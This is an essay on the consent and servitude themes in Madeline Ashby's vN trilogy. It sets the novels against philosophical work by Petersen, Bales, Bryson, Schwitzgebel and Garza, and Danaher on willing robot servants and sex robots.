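The third chapter of *iD* ends as Mitch Powell, a pastor from New Eden Ministries, steps off a supply boat. The plan Nicoll described, to make Javier kill Amy, then goes ahead. Michael Whiteman, another Goodreads reviewer, writes that a religious fanatic (presumably Powell) abuses the failsafe to force Javier to poison her. Reactor describes Amy as "apparently killed", since a backup of her survives somewhere. Javier spends most of the book looking for it.

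The poisoning shows that Javier's inability to refuse a human can endanger a third person. Amy trusts him and lets him close to her, so anyone who controls him can get close to her too. *Re-Read* connects this directly to her decision not to disable his failsafe, which left him exposed and was then "used against him". Her refusal to free him also let her enemies use him against her.

The poisoning is also hard to reconcile with Sarton's theory, because if Javier's failsafe treats Amy as human, poisoning her ought to trigger it. Perhaps a real human in front of him takes priority over one who only passes for human, or perhaps he doesn't understand what the poison will do. One Goodreads reviewer found his betrayal of her hard to believe.

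Ria Bridges, also on Goodreads, writes that early in the book a human uses the failsafe to rape Javier, who feels guilty about it. If a vN's forced yes isn't consent, Javier shouldn't be blamed for it, or for the poison. He evidently feels otherwise, and sets out to redeem himself.

### Did Ashby explore consent or only raise it?

In a Strange Horizons piece on the first novel, Berlin asked whether vN can consent to anything in a relationship with a human if their programming leaves them unable to contradict one. She thought it a shame that Ashby raised the question but did not explore it. *iD* came out the following year, and *Re-Read* credits it with considering consent "from every angle". It goes much further than *vN*: the two main characters argue about consent at length, and much of the plot follows from how the argument ends.

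Berlin asked about vN and humans, but the long argument is between two robots. Neither of the human clients whom Javier recalls at the start of *iD* asks whether he could have said no. Later he seduces people for his own purposes, such as getting at Amy's backup. Bridges calls these encounters more willing, but isn't convinced that Ashby made the difference clear. They do differ, because Javier starts them for his own reasons. But consent includes being able to stop, and the failsafe makes that hard for him whenever the other person wants to go on.

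According to Whiteman, the book ends with the failsafe removed worldwide. This frees Javier but doesn't address the hardest question in his dispute with Amy. She hesitated to change one vN who had begged her to, yet by the end every vN on earth has been changed, and most of them can hardly have been asked.

Frank and Nyholm (2017), in *Robot sex and consent*, ask whether it is conceivable, possible and desirable for humanoid robots to be able to consent to sex. They consider arguments for and against each, and examine how consent depends on free will and consciousness. They also suggest that relationships between consenting humans and robots could set a good example for human ones. In Ashby's world, the first two answers are fairly clear. Amy is conscious and repeatedly says no to Javier, and hackers had broken the failsafe in some vN before she existed. The third answer depends on whom one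 asks. Javier wants to be able to consent badly enough to risk three days dissolved in the island. New Eden's customers would have less reason to want this, since a robot that can consent can also refuse its owner.

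## Is it wrong to build a mind that is happy to serve?

A more careful maker than New Eden might have built robots that served people gladly and came to no harm if they stopped. The philosopher Steve Petersen argued in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007) that making such servants could be permissible. He accepts that a sufficiently intelligent robot would be a person, that nobody can own a person, and that slavery is wrong whatever the slave's body is made of. But he thinks slavery requires forcing someone to work against their will, and a robot might want to do the work.

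Petersen's standard example is a robot that loves doing laundry. Its makers give it this desire from the start, so they don't overwrite any earlier wishes, and clean clothes please it as much as sex pleases a human. Breeders gave retrievers a love of fetching, and nobody wrongs a retriever by letting it fetch. A Kantian might object that people would be using the robot as a means. Petersen answers that they also use a shopkeeper as a means, which is fine as long as they respect the shopkeeper's own ends. Respecting the robot's ends could be demanding. Petersen writes in *Designing People to Serve* (2011) that if everyone took up nudity and the laundry ran out, people would have to dirty some clothes for the robot.

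The usual objection is that the same reasoning would allow scientists to breed humans for menial work, like the Delta caste in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Petersen finds that repugnant too, but thinks it surprisingly hard to say why. One possible reason is that the Deltas have lost a natural human life, but robots have no natural life to lose. Another is that a life of laundry is a poor one. Yet a factory that made a sculptor instead would have made a different robot, so the launderer can't complain that it might have been a sculptor. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Petersen concedes that making a launderer rather than a sculptor might still be wrong, because the world would contain less well-being. But he doubts that it is wrong to add a contented launderer to a world that already has sculptors. If it were, people should also stop animals from breeding, since animals'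 pleasures are simpler still.

### Do the vN refute Petersen?

The vN make a poor counterexample, because Petersen would condemn making them too. He says it would be wrong to design a person who will predictably be miserable, or one who craves dangerous tasks. He also thinks a robot might reason its way out of its love of laundry, as Gandhi reasoned his way out of eating, and that forcing it to keep doing laundry would then be slavery. Javier has likewise come to object to the hold his love for humans has on him, but he can't escape the failsafe. A vN that gives in to a human only to save its own mind is a slave by Petersen's definition.

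It is less obvious that the design makes vN miserable. A vN with a home and enough metal to eat could live quite well, and much of their misery comes from how people treat them. But Petersen's test is whether a designer could have predicted the misery, and New Eden could have, because it built robots that find it very hard to refuse a human and meant them to live with whoever the Rapture left behind.

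The novels pose a stronger challenge to an assumption behind Petersen's examples, that the people the robot serves are decent. The vN most resemble another robot he imagines, whose greatest pleasure is making other people happy. He argues that commissioning it would be no worse than giving birth to a very generous human. Nobody can do much harm with a robot's wish for clean clothes, but a robot that wants people to be happy will tend to want whatever they want. Someone like Q.B. would not need a failsafe to keep such a robot, because it would stay of its own accord and comfort him when he cried, as Rei does.

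Petersen could reply that Q.B. keeps Rei hungry, and that Rei is too young to reflect on her desires, which he thinks a person must be able to do. These are good replies about Rei, but they wouldn't apply to an adult robot that had enough to eat and was happy to let a cruel man do as he liked. In *Is it good for them too?* (2016), Petersen suggests that designing a robot to serve humans sexually may be very good for the robot. Ashby's novels make that hard to accept without asking which humans will have the robot.

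Petersen himself warns that people would have strong economic reasons to convince themselves that robot servitude was harmless, as decent thinkers once did about human slavery. He therefore recommends a wide margin for error. In 2011 he admitted that he sometimes couldn't shake the feeling that there was "something ethically fishy" about his conclusion.

### Self-respect and a chance to change

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, try to explain what seems wrong with building a mind that is happy to serve. They borrow a talking cow from Douglas Adams that comes to a restaurant table, recommends its own rump and looks forward to becoming dinner. In their version, the cow has the mind of a person. It is happy and nobody is forcing it, but it thinks its life matters less than a diner's meal. They blame the designers, who made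 the cow the diners' equal but left it unable to recognize that. So their first rule for artificial persons is to design them with a proper sense of their own worth.

Schwitzgebel and Garza's second rule is to give such persons the time and experience to question their values and perhaps change them. They compare two conscious space probes that both dive joyfully into the Sun for the sake of science. One wakes up already wanting to do this, while the other grows up with robot parents, goes to school, and chooses the mission after thinking for a long time about how to live. They argue that the second probe chooses more freely, even if the two reason identically on the way down.

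Javier would show more self-respect than the cow, since he doesn't think humans are worth more than he is. But his design implies that they are, because only human suffering triggers the failsafe.

The vN plainly fail the second rule. Mack was helping to manage a restaurant at about six months old. Amy, who had a slow childhood and a broken failsafe, was raised more like the second probe and could make up her own mind about humans. A childhood alone would not be enough for an ordinary vN, which could go to school for years, meet every kind of person, and still be unable to stop loving the ones who hurt it.

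### Bales on autonomy

In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) considers the case most favorable to Petersen. He imagines servants that enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral, may leave whenever they like, and have wanted to serve since they came into existence. He still thinks there are strong reasons not to make them, because their makers would impair their autonomy, or ability to govern themselves.

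Bales's first reason is that such a servant's desires depend entirely on someone else's. It wants to vacuum only because a human wants a clean room. Bales compares it to a wife, described by the philosopher Thomas Hill in 1973, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants. Bales thinks her autonomy suffers even if she is content. His second reason is that, although parents and genes shape everyone's desires, the makers of a willing servant choose its desires to suit themselves, which Bales considers disrespectful to the servant as an agent.

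Bales also answers the non-identity problem, using Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery. The child may be better off than if it had never existed, yet the couple act wrongly. Bales concludes that creating someone can be wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off. Petersen had discussed a similar case, in which a miller's daughter promises her firstborn to Rumpelstiltskin, and admitted that it was counterintuitive to call her promise harmless. Kavka's example is more persuasive because the parents themselves arrange the slavery and profit from it.

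Bales's first reason doesn't fit the vN very well, because they have plenty of desires unrelated to serving humans. Javier, for example, wants to be with Amy and worries about his sons. The second reason fits the models that New Eden designed, but it is harder to apply once they start copying themselves, because Javier's sons inherit a love of humans that he didn't choose for them. Bales doubts that human parents who have a child in a very repressive society impair its autonomy just by creating it, since they need not intend it to have servile desires. Javier could make the same argument about his sons.

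Bales also draws on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that an implanted desire is a form of compulsion if its owner is practically unable to shed it. Humans may be unable to shed their desire for food, but they can shed many others. This account suits the vN better, because under it Javier's twelfth son is no freer than the first robot off the production line, even though his father didn't mean him to serve anyone.

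Bales admits that his argument relies on disputed theories of autonomy, and worries that he may be applying human standards to beings that don't need them. A robot that wanted only to vacuum might not miss having a life of its own. Javier would, so Bales's worry applies less to him.

### Keeping robots as tools

Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, would prevent the problem by building only robots that are tools. Despite her title, she doesn't want people to own persons, and she says it would be wrong to build a robot to which people had the same obligations as to a person. She thinks makers should back up each robot's memory and mass-produce its body, so that nobody would hesitate to save a human from a fire before a robot. They should also avoid giving robots a human shape if they can, and she sees no reason for them to make a robot suffer.

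New Eden did nearly the opposite of what Bryson advises, giving its robots human faces and making them ill to control them. If it had followed her advice, it could have sold machines for the rainforest and the hospital without wronging any of them, though they would not have been good companions after the Rapture. But her advice offers little help to the vN, who already exist.

Some people worry that using willing servants would teach humans to expect the same service from one another. In 2007 Petersen replied that a laundry robot would probably look nothing like a human, since its body might be one large laundry bin. That reply doesn't work for Ashby's vN, because a vN waitress looks exactly like a human one.

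### What happens when the failsafe goes

The failsafe protected humans from vN without protecting vN in return, and removing it takes away the humans' protection. Schwitzgebel and Garza concede that an artificial person free to change its values might be much less useful, and more dangerous to humanity, than one whose values its makers could fix in place. They say it might therefore be wise never to build such a person, a position close to Bryson's.

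*ReV* begins with the consequences of disabling the failsafe. One reviewer of *iD* wrote that the failsafe was gone worldwide by the end of that book, but according to Salon Futura, Amy has only begun to distribute a patch that disables it. Some of the first vN she frees work at the horror theme park where guests pay to kill them. The blogger garik16, in *SciFi/Fantasy Book Review* (2020), calls what they do next "wholesale slaughter". Governments then turn to the imprisoned LeMarque, who supposedly left a secret plan for getting rid of the vN and knows how valuable his help has become.

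Amy lives in Mecha, a city in Nagasaki harbor that is meant to be a haven for vN and humans. She secretly plans to take all the vN to Mars. Portia, who narrates nearly all of the book, thinks Amy will be too slow and that humans will find a weapon first. Salon Futura's reviewer found it "hard to escape the conviction that Portia is right".

She is right about the danger, since the governments really are looking for such a weapon, but her remedy is harder to defend. According to garik16, she kills a few humans in passing whenever she is annoyed, because it makes her feel better, which is not self-defense. She has also harmed her own kind, killing most of the copies she made of herself. Amy's plan would protect the vN without a massacre, but garik16 reads the novel as rejecting escape alone as a solution, because the persecution would happen again.

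The slaughter at the theme park is weak evidence that vN need a failsafe, because it shows what some of them do after guests have killed their colleagues for fun. Amy grew up in a loving home without a working failsafe, and she looks for a peaceful solution. Portia has also gone years without one, but she wants to kill everybody. Free humans vary nearly as much, but they can't copy themselves in months or spread through the internet, so a free vN like Portia is a far greater threat than a human with the same character.

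The ability to walk away is a smaller freedom than Amy's patch, but the failsafe makes even that hard for a vN. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic let two of its chatbot models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, end a conversation if a user remained abusive after repeated attempts to redirect them. Anthropic said it was deeply uncertain whether the models had any moral status, and presented the change as an easy precaution. The user could start a new conversation immediately, and the company told the models not to leave anyone who might be in immediate danger.

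### Are the books about robots at all?

Bryson notes that critics traditionally read stories about artificial minds as being about humans, while many science fiction writers and readers think they are examining the future. Ashby does both in her professional work. She has compared Amy's discovery that people see her as a doll to what happens to girls, and Salon Futura wrote that the trilogy should make people consider how they treat other species and one another. The theme continues in her 2024 novel *Glass Houses*, a murder mystery about a startup that turns emotions into currency. Ashby described it as partly about "being a woman in tech and doing emotional labour".

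The trilogy would have little bearing on Petersen's argument if it were only about women, since no company designed women to want to serve. But Bales uses Hill's deferential wife to argue about machines, much as Ashby uses machines to write about girls. Both comparisons depend on a habit that wives and robots can share, putting someone else's wishes first, though they acquire it differently. A woman who learned to defer may be able to unlearn it, and other people can help her, whereas Javier needs someone to rebuild his mind.

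Robots might also affect women in a more direct way, even if the robots have no minds at all. Danaher (2017), in *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate*, finds the same argument behind many objections to sex robots:

1. Sex robots represent ethically bad sexual norms.
2. If they do, making or using them will have bad consequences.
3. So they will have bad consequences, and somebody should probably do something about it.

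Sinziana Gutiu expects most sex robots to look like an idealized woman and always agree, so their users never have to ask or compromise. She fears this will distort people's understanding of consent and harm women. Kathleen Richardson, of the Campaign Against Sex Robots, objects that designers are copying the relationship between a client and a prostitute, in which only the client's wishes count.

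Danaher accepts that the symbolism is likely to be bad, but thinks people could reform it. Much then depends on the consequences, which he argues nobody can know before the technology exists. He proposes treating the technology's development as a social experiment, with standards like those for medical trials.

Q.B. predicts the opposite, claiming that having vN keeps him from hurting human children. Danaher's caution applies to this claim too, since Q.B. offers only his own word for it. Neither prediction settles whether Q.B. may treat Yui and Rei as he does, because they are persons and he is harming them. Danaher has to look for harm beyond the robots themselves because he is writing about robots that probably won't be persons.

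### A door that obeys

Ashby's short story "Domestic Violence" (2018), which Locus lists as a Sunburst Award finalist, features smart-home technology but no robot person. In *New fiction*, Ashby describes it as a story about abusers using that technology as a weapon, and about the chief of staff at a Toronto startup who decides to do something about it. An employee apologizes for having had trouble getting out of the house, probably because her husband has programmed the front door to stay locked until she does the chicken dance.

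In *The Complicated Relationship Between Abuse and Tech*, a lawyer who works on technology and domestic violence responds to the story. She points out that the reader never learns whether the husband hits his wife. He humiliates her, decides when she can leave and puts her job at risk without saying a word or leaving a mark. The lawyer's organization constantly gets calls about similar surveillance and control, and often has to tell callers that the law hasn't caught up. She thinks technology gives abusers more opportunities but hasn't changed domestic violence itself, which always included this kind of control.

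The door is close to the kind of robot that Bryson recommends. It has no feelings, it doesn't look human, and nobody wrongs it by using it. It is also perfectly obedient, which is why it is useful to the husband. A vN guarding the same door would at least have started to feel sick when it saw his wife's distress.

In the story, the chief of staff uses technology to take revenge on abusers. The lawyer finds some hope in this because victims can get many of the same tools. But someone whose husband controls the front door won't always be able to get them, and in the story a colleague has to act.
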